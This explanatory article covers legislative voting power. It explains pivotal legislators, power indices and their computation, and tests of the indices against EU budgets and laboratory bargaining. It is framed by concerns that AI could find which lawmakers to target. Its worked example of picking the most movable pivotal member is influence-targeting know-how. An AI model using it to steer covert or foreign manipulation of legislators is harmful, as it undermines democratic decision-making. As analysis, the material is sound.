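# Measuring pivotal influence in legislatures and what AI targeting could exploit

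## What does it mean for a legislator to be pivotal?

A legislator is pivotal, or decisive, when changing their vote, or one procedural decision they control, would change the result. Scholars have measured this kind of influence since the 1940s, mostly to compare voting rules. In the 2023 New York Times essay *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier warned that an AI system trained on the right data could identify key legislators and find the weakest points in policymaking. They argued that it could then exploit those points through messages, publicity campaigns and political bargaining, faster and more cheaply than human lobbyists can.

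AI targeting means using machine predictions to choose which legislators to influence, when and how. Whether it could work depends first on whether anyone can tell which legislators matter for a given bill, and when.

### The path of a bill

Most legislatures take a bill through roughly the same stages: introduction, study in committee, scheduling, a vote of the full chamber, the same steps in a second chamber if there is one, and then signature or veto by the executive. The United States Congress is a useful case because one person can stop or stall a bill at many of these stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes these stages in order.

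Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. If one member declines, another can do it, so nobody is pivotal at this stage. The bill then goes to the committee that covers its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can study, and the chair chooses which ones get a hearing, where witnesses comment on the proposal, or a markup, where the committee amends the text and votes on sending it to the full chamber. That vote needs only a majority of the committee, but the chair's earlier choice often has more influence on the bill's fate. A bill can reach the floor without the committee's approval, but this is uncommon, so a chair who does nothing can usually stop a bill without a vote.

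In the House, the leaders of the majority party decide which bills come to the floor. Most bills go through a fast procedure that forbids floor amendments and needs two-thirds of those voting. For each of the others, the leaders ask the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the minority nine to four, to set how long members may debate the bill and which amendments they may offer. Senate leaders have less control over the schedule. The quick way to bring up a bill is to ask for unanimous consent, and a single objection defeats the request. A senator who warns the leader of an objection in advance is said to have placed a hold. One objection can't block a bill by itself, because the leader can still move to take it up, but that route normally takes several days and the support of three-fifths of the Senate.

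In the House, a simple majority can pass any bill considered under a special rule. In the Senate, no rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions, so senators can filibuster, which means prolonging debate or otherwise delaying to prevent a vote. The Senate can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. At least sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths agree (usually 60 senators), at most 30 hours of consideration remain. Passage then takes a simple majority. For a contested bill, the sixtieth vote for cloture is usually harder to get than the fifty-first vote for passage, so it usually decides the outcome.

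Both chambers must agree to identical text. If their versions differ, they either exchange amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group of members from both chambers that negotiates a compromise. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must accept the compromise, and neither chamber can amend it afterward. Because the committee is small, each negotiator has a much better chance of being pivotal than a member voting on the floor. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill; if he does neither, it normally becomes law. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and it rarely does. That makes the President pivotal for nearly every bill that lacks a very large majority.

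### Rules, positions and the agenda

A legislator's power to decide a result can come from the voting rule, from where the members stand on the issue, or from control of the agenda.

The voting rule sets the quota, the number of votes or total voting weight needed to pass a proposal. A set of members who can pass a proposal together is a winning coalition, and a member is pivotal to it if the others would fall short of the quota alone. Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. All three have the same power, even though the largest has more than three times as many votes as the smallest, because no member can win alone and any two can win together.

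A party can also hold seats and never be pivotal. Suppose four disciplined parties hold 30, 30, 30 and 10 seats out of 100, and passage takes 51. The party of ten can lift one large party only to 40, and two large parties already have 60 without it, so its vote never changes the outcome. Napel calls such a voter a null player. A power index gives each member's chance of being pivotal, computed from the voting rule under a stated assumption about how votes fall. Napel notes that the indices describe a rule across all conceivable issues and may help little in predicting one particular vote, where alliances, arguments and friendships can matter more than the rule.

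Which member is pivotal depends on members' positions as well as the voting rule. We can place the possible policies on a line, say from low spending to high. A member's ideal point is the policy that member likes best, and the status quo is the policy that stays in force if no proposal passes. If the 100 senators are ordered from thriftiest to most generous, support for a bill that raises spending comes from the generous end. With a quota of 60, the deciding senator is the 41st from the thrifty end. For a veto override with all 100 voting, it is the 34th. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel built a theory of US lawmaking on this observation in *Pivotal Politics*. He argues that the vote that matters is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. The gridlock interval is the range of status quo policies that no proposal can gather enough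 votes to change.

Quotas can change too. In steps taken in 2013, 2017 and 2025, the Senate lowered the cloture threshold for nominations to a simple majority. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of the Senate in January 2027, are weighing five approaches to the filibuster for legislation. It adds that President Trump's veto could leave even the most sweeping of them without effect until 2029. If the Senate drops the 60-vote threshold for legislation, the pivotal senator on a bill the President opposes will still be the one whose vote completes the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

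Analysts usually estimate ideal points from roll-call votes, in which a clerk or an electronic system records each member's choice by name. Both chambers of Congress settle many other questions by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual choices. Before the Senate's final vote on the large tax and spending bill of 2025, Senator John Barrasso asked for "the yeas and nays" and enough colleagues seconded him. The clerk then called the roll, and the Congressional Record (2025) printed each senator's vote. Records like this are one reason Sanders and Schneier (2021), in *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, a technical sketch of how an AI system might represent politics as data, consider legislatures a logical first test case.

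Agenda control is the power to decide what members vote on, in what form and in what order. Gatekeeping is a form of agenda control that keeps a proposal from coming to a vote. A committee chair can do this by not acting on a bill, and a House leader can do it by never scheduling one. Even complete roll-call records contain nothing about bills that never came up for a vote.

### Pivotal and movable

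Whether a legislator is worth trying to persuade depends on more than whether they are pivotal. Suppose a legislature has 100 members and a quota of 51, and a bill to subsidise ferries already has 60 committed supporters. The bill is stuck in a nine-member committee. The chair, Adeyemi, could release it but has opposed ferry subsidies for twenty years. A petition signed by five committee members would also release it. Four have signed and three never will. The remaining member, Rask, is undecided and wants a longer phase-in for island routes. Outside the committee, a backbencher called Finch leans against the bill but would change sides after one friendly conversation.

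An advocate for the ferries has a month to lobby one of them. Suppose the month would raise the chance that Adeyemi releases the bill from 1% to 2%, the chance that Rask signs from 30% to 60%, and the chance that Finch votes yes from 20% to 90%.

| Member | Chance of being pivotal | Rise in the chance of a favourable choice | Rise in the bill's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | 70% | 1 point | 0.7 points |
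| Rask | 99% | 30 points | 29.7 points |
| Finch | 0% | 70 points | 0 points |

Adeyemi is pivotal whenever Rask does not sign, which is 70% of the time, and Rask is pivotal whenever Adeyemi refuses. Finch is never pivotal, because the bill has nine votes to spare on the floor. The change in the probability of the outcome, shown in the last column, equals the chance that the member is pivotal times the change in that member's own probability, shown in the two columns before it. Adeyemi is often pivotal but nearly impossible to move, and Finch is easy to move but never pivotal, so the month is best spent on Rask. Rask is the leverage point, meaning the person or procedural step at which a given effort changes the probability of the outcome most. If the three took different amounts of effort to approach, the advocate would divide each gain by the effort required before comparing them.

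The multiplication is exact only if the members decide independently, but real legislators watch one another. The percentages are also harder to get than a count of signatures, because a figure like Rask's 30 points is a guess about how a person will respond to an argument.

The 2025 tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, is a real case of the same problem. Republicans brought it up under reconciliation, a budget procedure that rules out a filibuster, so it needed only a simple majority. On July 1 the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). By the strict definition, 51 people were pivotal, because the bill would have failed if Vance or any one of the 50 senators in favour had voted no. None of the 50 opponents was pivotal, since the bill would still have passed if one of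 them had voted yes.

Party leaders focused their last hours on a few holdouts. They had 53 Republican senators and needed 50, and NOTUS's *Inside Lisa Murkowski's 'Agonizing' Reconciliation Vote* describes four key holdouts. If the other 49 were secure, leaders needed only one of the four, so on numbers alone the four were interchangeable. But they differed in what it would take to win their votes. Thom Tillis had announced his retirement and had no reason to give way. Susan Collins faced a hard re-election race in Maine, where a no vote could help her. Rand Paul said his vote was in play if the Senate dropped a $5 trillion increase in the debt ceiling, which his leaders would not do.

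Lisa Murkowski of Alaska looked the most "gettable". The Washington Examiner's *How Trump's 'One Big, Beautiful Bill' passed in the Senate* (2025) describes the majority leader, the party whip and two other senators spending several hours in and out of talks with her. She won looser food-assistance rules for her state, a tax break for Alaskan whaling captains and a $50 billion fund for rural hospitals. She did not get a Medicaid preference for Alaska, because the Senate's parliamentarian, a procedural official with no vote, struck it out. The reporters partly inferred the motives, but the vote counts and concessions are on the public record.

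Political scientists would call those concessions vote buying, a term that covers offering a legislator anything of value in return for a vote, whether or not the offer is legal. Concessions written into a bill are lawful and routine, even though the term sounds like bribery.

The same bill also shows how quickly a pivotal position can disappear. The Lobby's *H.R. 1*, a bill-tracking page, lists the House's first vote, on May 22, as 215 to 214, with one member voting "present" and two not voting. All 215 yes voters were pivotal. The three members who voted neither yes nor no were also pivotal, because one more no would have tied the vote, and a tied motion fails in the House. On July 3 the House accepted the Senate's version by 218 to 214. No member was pivotal alone this time, because one defection would have left the vote at 217 to 215.

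### Who would use such measures

Whips, the party officers who count votes and try to hold members together, have always done this work by hand and by memory. Software has begun to do small parts of it. Jesus Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, reported in November that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had built an AI program that analyzed 114,647 social media posts from about six weeks to track factions among the party's members. Jeffries' office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material, and called it a short-lived personal experiment. Tracking factions through public posts is still some way from forecasting members' votes.

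Lobbyists and advocacy groups have a similar use for such measures, since their staff is limited and they could visit hundreds of offices. A foreign government that wants a trade or arms bill to fail might also use them. Sanders and Schneier count malicious foreign actors among those who might control a system of this kind.

Most lobbying is lawful, though, and much of it is useful. Committees invite industries and citizens' groups to testify because members need to hear what a bill would do. Rask, for example, needs someone to explain how the ferry timetable works on the islands. In a second essay, *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Sanders and Schneier call lobbying a normal part of policymaking and say it can help lawmakers reach fair decisions if it is well regulated. Their concern in that essay is microlegislation, a small change to legal text that serves a narrow interest and is hard to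 notice. In the New York Times essay, they also grant that cheap software could offer strategic advice to people who cannot afford a lobbyist. They expect the already powerful to gain more from it, because a program can identify the right legislator but cannot supply money or access.

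## How much power does a voting rule give each member?

The voting rule is the easiest source of pivotal influence to measure, because it is public and can be analyzed without knowing what members think. Researchers mostly use two power indices, which are based on different assumptions about how members vote and sometimes produce very different results.

### The two main indices

In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, the game theorists Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed an index of voting power and applied it to the US Congress, among other bodies. In their model, members join a bill's supporters one at a time, in random order. The member whose arrival brings the group up to the quota is pivotal, and a member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

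A body of n members has n! possible orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Suppose that s of the other members fall short of the quota without member i and reach it with i. Those s members can arrive before i in s! orders, and the rest can arrive after i in (n − s − 1)! orders. So:

Shapley–Shubik index of i = the sum of s! (n − s − 1)! / n! over every such group

Each order has exactly one pivotal member, so the indices of all members add up to 1.

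The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had already published a different measure in 1946, when the new United Nations raised the question of how to share out votes in a world assembly. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, describe how other scholars forgot his work and then reinvented it several times. The best-known reinventor was John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who was criticising weighted voting in 1965. The Penrose–Banzhaf index ignores the order of arrival and counts groups. The other n − 1 members can split into yes and no voters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so:

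Penrose–Banzhaf index of i = the number of groups that i turns from losing to winning / 2ⁿ⁻¹

These values usually don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total gives the normalised Banzhaf index, which shows only relative power.

Suppose disciplined parties A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 seats in a legislature, and the quota is 51. A can pass a bill with either of the others, while B and C together have only 50 seats. The parties can join a coalition in six orders. If A joins first, the next party to join is pivotal, so B is pivotal in ABC and C in ACB. A is pivotal in the other four orders, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. The Shapley–Shubik index is 4/6 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

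B and C can vote in four ways, and A's vote decides the result in all of them except when both vote no, so A's Penrose–Banzhaf index is 3/4. B's vote decides the result only when A votes yes and C votes no, so B's index is 1/4, and by the same reasoning C's is also 1/4. The three values add up to 5/4, so the normalised values are 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

On both indices, the party with 49 seats has no more power than the party with one seat, so a lobbyist would be wrong to assume that the second-largest party matters more than the smallest. If A won one more seat, it could pass every bill alone and the other two parties would have no power.

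From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community but could never change the result. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the other members' yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power* that Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible divisions, by luck alone. A legislator who usually wins may likewise have no influence over the result.

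### Coin flips or a shared leaning

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that each index equals the chance of being pivotal under its own simple model of how members vote. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) describes both models. The independence model, which gives the Penrose–Banzhaf index, draws a separate probability of voting yes for each member, at random between 0 and 1. This amounts to every member flipping a fair coin. The homogeneity model, which gives the Shapley–Shubik index, uses one probability for all members, drawn anew for each bill, because some bills appeal to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone.

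In the three-party example, A is pivotal unless B and C both vote no, so its probability of being pivotal is 1 − (1 − p)². This averages 2/3 over all values of p from 0 to 1. B is pivotal when A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p) and averages 1/6. With fair coins, p is always 1/2, so the probabilities are 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B.

Felsenthal and Machover object that the shared p turns the voters into clones, so the result no longer depends on the rule alone. Petróczy and Csató prefer a shared p for the EU, because one government's support for a bill makes others' support more likely. Neither model can represent two parties that reliably oppose each other, as parties do in many legislatures.

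The choice of model matters most when one large bloc faces many small voters. *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies* (Leech, 2010) calculates both indices for a British company whose largest shareholder held 35% of the votes and whose second-largest held 12.5%. The largest shareholder had 92% of the power and the second 0.3% on the normalised Banzhaf index, compared with 51% and 8.9% on the Shapley–Shubik index. If small shareholders vote independently and at random, their votes nearly cancel out and the largest holder almost always decides, but if they lean the same way, they can often outvote it.

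### Influence over the result or a share of the prize

A member's power can mean the ability to change whether a bill passes, or the share of a fixed prize, such as ministries or money, that the member can expect from joining the winning side. Felsenthal and Machover call the first I-power, for influence, and the second P-power, for prize. They treat the Penrose–Banzhaf index as a measure of I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index as an estimate of P-power, since Shapley and Shubik derived it from a theory of how players divide winnings. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that P-power is a coherent idea, arguing that most laws affect everyone, including the losers, and don't give the winners a prize to divide.

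In a three-member committee under majority rule, a member is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens half the time if they vote by coin flip. Under unanimity, a member is pivotal only when both others vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time. Switching from majority rule to unanimity therefore halves each member's influence, but the member's expected share of a prize and Shapley–Shubik index both stay at one third.

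Raising the Senate's quota from 51 to 60 has a similar effect. If all 100 senators vote by coin flip, each one's chance of being pivotal falls from 0.080 to 0.013, while the Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/100. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman distinguished a member's power to prevent action, which is the chance that the member could have stopped a bill that passed, from the power to initiate action, which is the chance that the member could have rescued a bill that failed. Moving from 51 votes to 60 raises a senator's power to prevent action from 0.086 to 0.23 and cuts the power to initiate it from 0.074 to 0.007. The first measure is relevant to someone trying to kill a bill, and the second to someone trying to pass it.

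Three other indices are less common. R. J. Johnston's index, from 1978, gives one point to each winning coalition and splits the point equally among the members whose departure would make the coalition lose. Deegan and Packel, also in 1978, counted only minimal winning coalitions, in which every member is necessary, and assumed that the members share the benefit equally. Holler's index, from 1982, uses the same coalitions but gives every member full credit, because Holler treated the benefit as a public good.

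Some power indices can give a larger party less power than a smaller one. For parties with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 seats and a quota of 51, Napel calculates that Holler's index gives the party with 20 seats 2/15 of the power and each party with 15 seats 3/15. Felsenthal and Machover think such results disqualify an index. Napel thinks they may still reveal something about the particular voting body.

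Napel suggests the Penrose–Banzhaf index when an outsider puts a fixed proposal to the members, and the Shapley–Shubik index when the proposal adjusts to what members want along a scale such as left to right. The first index therefore fits the question of whose vote could sink a finished bill, while the second fits a bill still under negotiation, when the pivotal member can demand changes, as Murkowski did in 2025.

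### When every vote counts the same

Most legislatures give each member one vote. Suppose a chamber has 2k + 1 members and decides by simple majority. A member is pivotal when the other 2k split evenly. If each of them votes by flipping a fair coin, the chance of an even split is (2k)! / (k! k! 2²ᵏ).

By Stirling's formula, m! is close to √(2πm) × (m/e)ᵐ for large m. Applying this to all three factorials makes the large powers cancel and leaves √(4πk) / (2πk), which equals 1/√(πk). Since k is about n/2, the chance of being pivotal is approximately √(2/(πn)), which is Penrose's approximation. For the 435 members of the House, it gives 0.038, or about one vote in 26. The Shapley–Shubik index for each member is 1/435, or 0.0023.

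The figure of 0.038 depends heavily on the assumption that each member votes yes with probability 0.5. If that probability is 0.55, the chance that a given member is pivotal falls to about 0.004. Averaging over all possible values of the probability gives 0.0023, which is why the two indices differ so much.

Whichever assumption is used, all 435 House members have the same power index, because the rule treats them as interchangeable. An index can help someone choose whom to approach only if members vote in blocs, hold unequal numbers of votes, or have a veto.

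Blocs can have a lot of power in theory. Suppose 20 members of the House agree always to vote together while the other 415 flip coins. The bloc is pivotal if the others cast between 198 and 217 yes votes, which happens about 67% of the time. The 20 members' individual chances of being pivotal add up to 77%, but a bloc's power isn't the sum of its members' power. The 67% is also unreliable as a forecast, since the other 415 members belong to parties. If one party has 218 seats and perfect discipline, it decides every vote, and the bloc of 20 is powerless unless it belongs to that party. In that case, the people worth approaching are those who decide the party's position.

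A voting rule doesn't show whether a bloc exists. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, the Maryland delegate Luther Martin feared that each state's representatives would vote as a bloc and that the large states would dominate. Felsenthal and Machover credit him with the first rough attempt to measure voting power. But the state blocs he assumed in his calculation never formed, and representatives divided by party, region and economic interest instead.

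Penrose applied his result to a world assembly where each nation's delegate follows the national majority. A citizen's influence is then the chance of deciding the national vote times the chance that the delegate decides the assembly's vote. The chance of deciding the national vote varies inversely with the square root of the population, so a nation with four times as many people needs twice the voting power in the assembly for its citizens to have equal influence. This square-root rule also assumes that votes are independent coin flips. Napel explains that if citizens of the same country tend to agree, equal influence can instead require Shapley–Shubik values in proportion to population.

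### The House, the Senate and the president

No set of voting weights can represent American lawmaking. A coalition of the president, 51 senators and 218 representatives wins. If two such coalitions trade one of the first's senators for one of the second's representatives, the first has only 50 senators and the second only 217 representatives, so both lose. Under a system of weights, the trade would leave their combined weight unchanged, so at least one of them would still reach the quota.

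The indices still apply, because they need only a list of winning coalitions. Powers (2019), in *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System*, models the system with 537 players. A bill passes with the president, 218 representatives and 51 votes from the senators and vice president together, or with 290 representatives and 67 senators and no president. Applying the two formulas to her counts of pivotal positions gives these values:

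| Player | Penrose–Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 25% | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| One senator | 2.0% | 0.31% | 0.41% |
| Vice president | 2.0% | 0.31% | 0.27% |
| One representative | 0.96% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| All senators, added up | – | 31% | 41% |
| All representatives, added up | – | 65% | 42% |

With coin flips, each chamber passes a bill half the time, so the president decides a quarter of all bills. A senator is decisive only when the other votes in the Senate split evenly, which has a probability of 0.080, and the House passes the bill and the president signs it, which has a probability of a quarter. Together these give 0.020. Overrides barely affect these figures, since the chance of at least 290 heads in 435 fair coin flips is below one in a hundred billion. Overrides do matter when members share a leaning p. The president is then pivotal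 when p lies roughly between 1/2, where both chambers start to pass the bill, and 2/3, where they can override a veto. That range covers one sixth of the scale, close to the 16.3% in the table.

The president has about 39 times a senator's power on one index and about 13 times on the other, but the ranking of president, senator and representative is less dependent on the index. Powers proves that the president outranks a senator and a senator outranks a representative on every standard index, for any Senate quota from 51 to 100. The vice president ranks above a representative on some indices and below on others.

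The filibuster widens the gap in power between senators and representatives. If a bill needs 60 senators and each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, a senator is about six times as likely as a representative to be pivotal, compared with about twice at a quota of 51. Both are pivotal less often than at a quota of 51, but the senator's chance falls less. Powers finds that the House would have to require 401 votes to pass a bill for representatives to overtake senators on every index.

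These figures leave out committees, party leaders and the schedule, so a committee chair has the same index as any other representative.

### The Council of the European Union

The Council brings together one minister from each of the 27 member states. Most of its decisions need a qualified majority of at least 55% of the states (15 of them) representing at least 65% of the population. A minority that blocks a proposal by representing more than 35% of the population must include at least four states. Germany, France and Italy have 47% of the population, but they need a fourth state to block a proposal.

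Petróczy and Csató calculated exact Shapley–Shubik indices for this rule from the population figures the Council adopted in December 2022. They left out the four-state condition, which affects only 21 coalitions.

| Member state | Share of EU population | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.59% | 17.87% |
| France | 15.16% | 13.60% |
| Poland | 8.41% | 6.84% |
| Belgium | 2.60% | 2.62% |
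| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% |

Germany has about 155 times Malta's population but only about 22 times its power, because each counts as one state toward the 15 needed to pass a proposal. Twenty of the 27 states have a larger share of the power than of the population, and together they have only a quarter of the EU's people.

Only 13.2% of the possible coalitions can pass a proposal. A Franco-German working group suggested in 2023 that both thresholds should be 60%. Although this would lower one threshold and raise the other, Petróczy and Csató found that it would raise the number of states required to 17, shift power strongly toward small countries, and reduce the share of winning coalitions to 8.4%.

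A power index can rank the Council's members, unlike the House's, so a lobbyist can learn something from it. But ministers vote on proposals that the Commission drafts and that usually also need the European Parliament's agreement. Napel reports that this has led some scholars to call for a moratorium on studies based on power indices. He also cites his own work with Mika Widgrén, which compared the indices with a model of strategic bargaining in the EU and found them a fairly good first approximation. Because this work compares one model with another, it doesn't show whether the indices match what governments actually obtain.

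### Computing the indices

The direct method is to go through every coalition and check who is pivotal. A computer can do this for the Council's roughly 134 million coalitions, but the 537 American players can form 2⁵³⁷, too many for any computer to list. In general, computing the indices exactly belongs to a class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method that always works.

Particular cases are much easier. The American players fall into four types, so Powers can count coalitions by how many players of each type they contain, without listing them. When members have whole-number weights, dynamic programming works well. The program adds one member at a time and updates a table of how many coalitions have each total weight, so it never needs to record who is in which coalition.

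In the 50–49–1 legislature, the possible totals without A are 0, 1, 49 and 50, with one coalition for each. A's 50 seats are pivotal when the total is between 1 and 50, as it is for three of the four coalitions, so A's index is 3/4. The number of steps grows with the number of members times the total weight, instead of doubling with each new member. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the table must also record how many members each coalition has, and for the Council it must track population as well as the number of states. Petróczy and Csató rounded each country's population to the nearest ten thousand to get suitable whole numbers.

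If the weights or the voting rule make exact calculation impractical, random sampling gives an estimate. A program draws random coalitions, or random orders of arrival, and records how often each member is pivotal. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Small probabilities need many draws to estimate precisely. For example, estimating a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/435 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 43,000 random orders.

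An ordinary laptop can calculate how much power a voting rule gives each member, and free online calculators cover small bodies with weighted votes. A lobbyist could have had these numbers decades ago without AI.

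## Do power indices predict who gets what?

Researchers cannot observe power directly, so they test the indices against measurable benefits that powerful members should get more of, such as money, ministries and favourable wording in laws. The indices do well in some tests and badly in others, depending mostly on what the members are deciding.

### The European Union's budget

The strongest evidence for the indices comes from EU spending, which came to about €148 billion in 2013 and went mostly to poorer regions and to farming. Governments bargain over it in the Council, and the European Parliament also has a say. Kauppi, Widgren and Carrillo (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, compared two explanations of how much each member state received from 1976 to 2001. On the "needs" view, spending reflects solidarity, so countries with a lot of farming or low incomes get more. On the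 power view, governments use their votes to win money for themselves.

The test is a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same:

budget share = a + b × power index + c × share of EU farm output + d × relative income per head

*Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, 2015) reports that the original estimates of b, the coefficient on voting power, were between 0.545 and 0.645 for total spending, using the Shapley–Shubik index. Members' budget shares add up to 1, as do their index values, so a coefficient of 0.6 means roughly that 60% of the money is distributed in proportion to voting power. Kauppi and colleagues therefore attributed at least 60% of spending to power politics and the rest to needs.

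Their estimate rose to as much as 90% when they used indices that allow for stable alliances between countries. This figure is weaker evidence about the voting rule than the first, because the rule doesn't specify who is allied with whom, and an analyst who can choose the alliances has more room to fit the data.

Zaporozhets and colleagues extended the data to 2012 and tried a different measure of power, the nucleolus, which the mathematician David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. The nucleolus divides a prize so that the largest complaint of any coalition is as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. A coalition's complaint is the amount it could win on its own minus what its members receive under the division.

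The Shapley–Shubik index and the nucleolus can differ widely. In the legislature where parties A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 seats, the index gives A two thirds of the prize and B and C a sixth each. But A and B have enough votes without C, so A could offer to split C's sixth with B. C would then offer to accept less than B. Since A needs only one of them, B and C can keep underbidding each other until neither gets anything, and the nucleolus gives the whole prize to A.

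In a simple regression on the longer data set, the coefficient on power was 0.545 with the Shapley–Shubik index and 0.221 with the nucleolus. At 2013 spending levels, five extra percentage points of power would be worth about €4 billion a year on the first estimate and €1.6 billion on the second. Yet the two regressions fit almost equally well, explaining 88% and 84% of the variation in budget shares. The gap in fit shrank to one percentage point when Zaporozhets and colleagues allowed for enlargement.

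They also used methods designed for shares, since a linear model can predict a share below zero. In the most elaborate version, power had about twice the effect of farm output when measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, and about two thirds of its effect when measured by the nucleolus. They concluded that power matters, but less than the earlier work suggested. Part of the difference between the two measures may arise because the nucleolus can give zero to members who are sometimes pivotal. In 1973 it gave the four largest countries a quarter of the power each and the other members none.

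Neither version shows whether votes cause the payments. Large countries have more votes, but they also have more regions, roads and laboratories that can qualify for EU money, and the regressions control only for farming and income. Voting weights also change only when countries join or a treaty takes effect, so the 575 yearly observations contain far fewer independent cases. The regression did fit worse when Zaporozhets and colleagues replaced the indices with raw voting weights, which favours the indices over a simple count of votes.

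### Dividing money in the laboratory

Unlike historians of the EU, experimenters can change a voting rule while holding everything else constant. In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) recruited 160 students and had each small group divide 120 points among its members. Any member could propose a division at any time, and the first proposal to collect enough votes took effect. The students played ten rounds with changing partners and earned three or four pence per point.

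There were three games. In the veto game, members held 3, 2 and 2 votes and needed 5, so nothing could pass without the strongest member. The same coalitions win as in the 50–49–1 legislature. The symmetric game had the same votes but a quota of 4, so any two members could win. The enlarged game kept the quota of 5 and added a fourth member with one vote. The table compares the predicted points with the average earned in the last four rounds.

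| Game and member | Nucleolus | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: 3 votes | 120 | 80 | 72 | 91 |
| Veto: 2 votes | 0 | 20 | 24 | 14 |
| Symmetric: 3 votes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Symmetric: 2 votes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Enlarged: 3 votes | 40 | 50 | 50 | 69 |
| Enlarged: 2 votes | 40 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Enlarged: 1 vote | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The indices predicted the direction of change better than its size. The strongest member has 38% of the votes in the enlarged game, compared with 43% in the symmetric game. Both standard indices predict that this member will gain anyway, an effect called the paradox of new members. The member did gain, but its earnings rose by 22 points, about twice the predicted amount.

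The veto game also shows that how well an index predicts payoffs can depend on the players' experience. The strongest member averaged 80.6 points over all ten rounds, almost exactly the Shapley–Shubik value, but that member's payoff rose steadily as players learned to use their position. Across the three games, 17 of the 48 groups split the points equally among everyone in the first round, and only two did in the last.

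The one-vote member of the enlarged game earned almost nothing because its vote matters only when both two-vote members join it against the strongest member. The indices count that coalition like any other, but it formed in only 8 of 160 games.

Other experiments found more support for the indices. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, by the economist Chris Geller and co-authors, describes experiments in which subjects controlled blocks of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms. The setup was designed to leave vote trading as the main political force. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices matched the power that subjects displayed, while other indices and simple proportionality to votes did not.

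In *Focused power*, Geller, Mustard and Shahwan (2013) had groups of six divide a purse by majority rule. They used each group's opening proposals to estimate the pull of obvious splits, such as equal shares, and removed that effect from the results. The remaining payments averaged 1.033 times the Shapley–Shubik values. On its own, an average near 1 is weak evidence that the index predicts individual payments, because overpayment to some members can cancel underpayment to others.

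### Ministries in coalition governments

When several parties form a government, they divide up the ministries. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition partners share rewards in proportion to the resources each brings, which for parties means seats. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004), in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, call this a strong regularity in parliamentary democracies, citing Browne and Franklin (1973) and Warwick and Druckman (2001, 2003).

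Gamson's law poses a problem for the power indices because it does not depend on who is pivotal. Suppose three parties hold 45, 45 and 9 of 99 seats. Any two can form a majority, so all three have the same power on either standard index. But Gamson's law predicts that a party of 45 governing with the party of 9 will take five sixths of the posts.

Fréchette and colleagues tested these numbers with groups of three dividing $30. The computer chose one proposal at random and the group voted on it, repeating the process until a proposal passed. David Baron and John Ferejohn's theory of this procedure predicts that the proposer gets two thirds and one partner gets a third, however many votes each has. With equal votes, experienced proposers took about 55%. Proposers with 45 votes took about the same share, far below the 83% that Gamson's law predicts, and they offered large and small partners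 nearly equal amounts. Proposers had an advantage, though a smaller one than the theory predicts, and extra votes that created no new winning coalitions brought almost none.

A second experiment tested Gamson's law under more favourable conditions. The three blocs held 2, 2 and 1 votes, and members took turns demanding a share of $50. In one version, each subject took home the bloc's winnings divided by its votes, like a party leader who must share with followers, so fairness favoured giving the larger bloc more. Even then, players moved away from Gamson's law with practice. Among inexperienced one-vote players who joined the smallest possible winning coalition, 55% received a share closer to Gamson's prediction than to an even split. The proportion fell to 27% among experienced players, and to none in their last five rounds.

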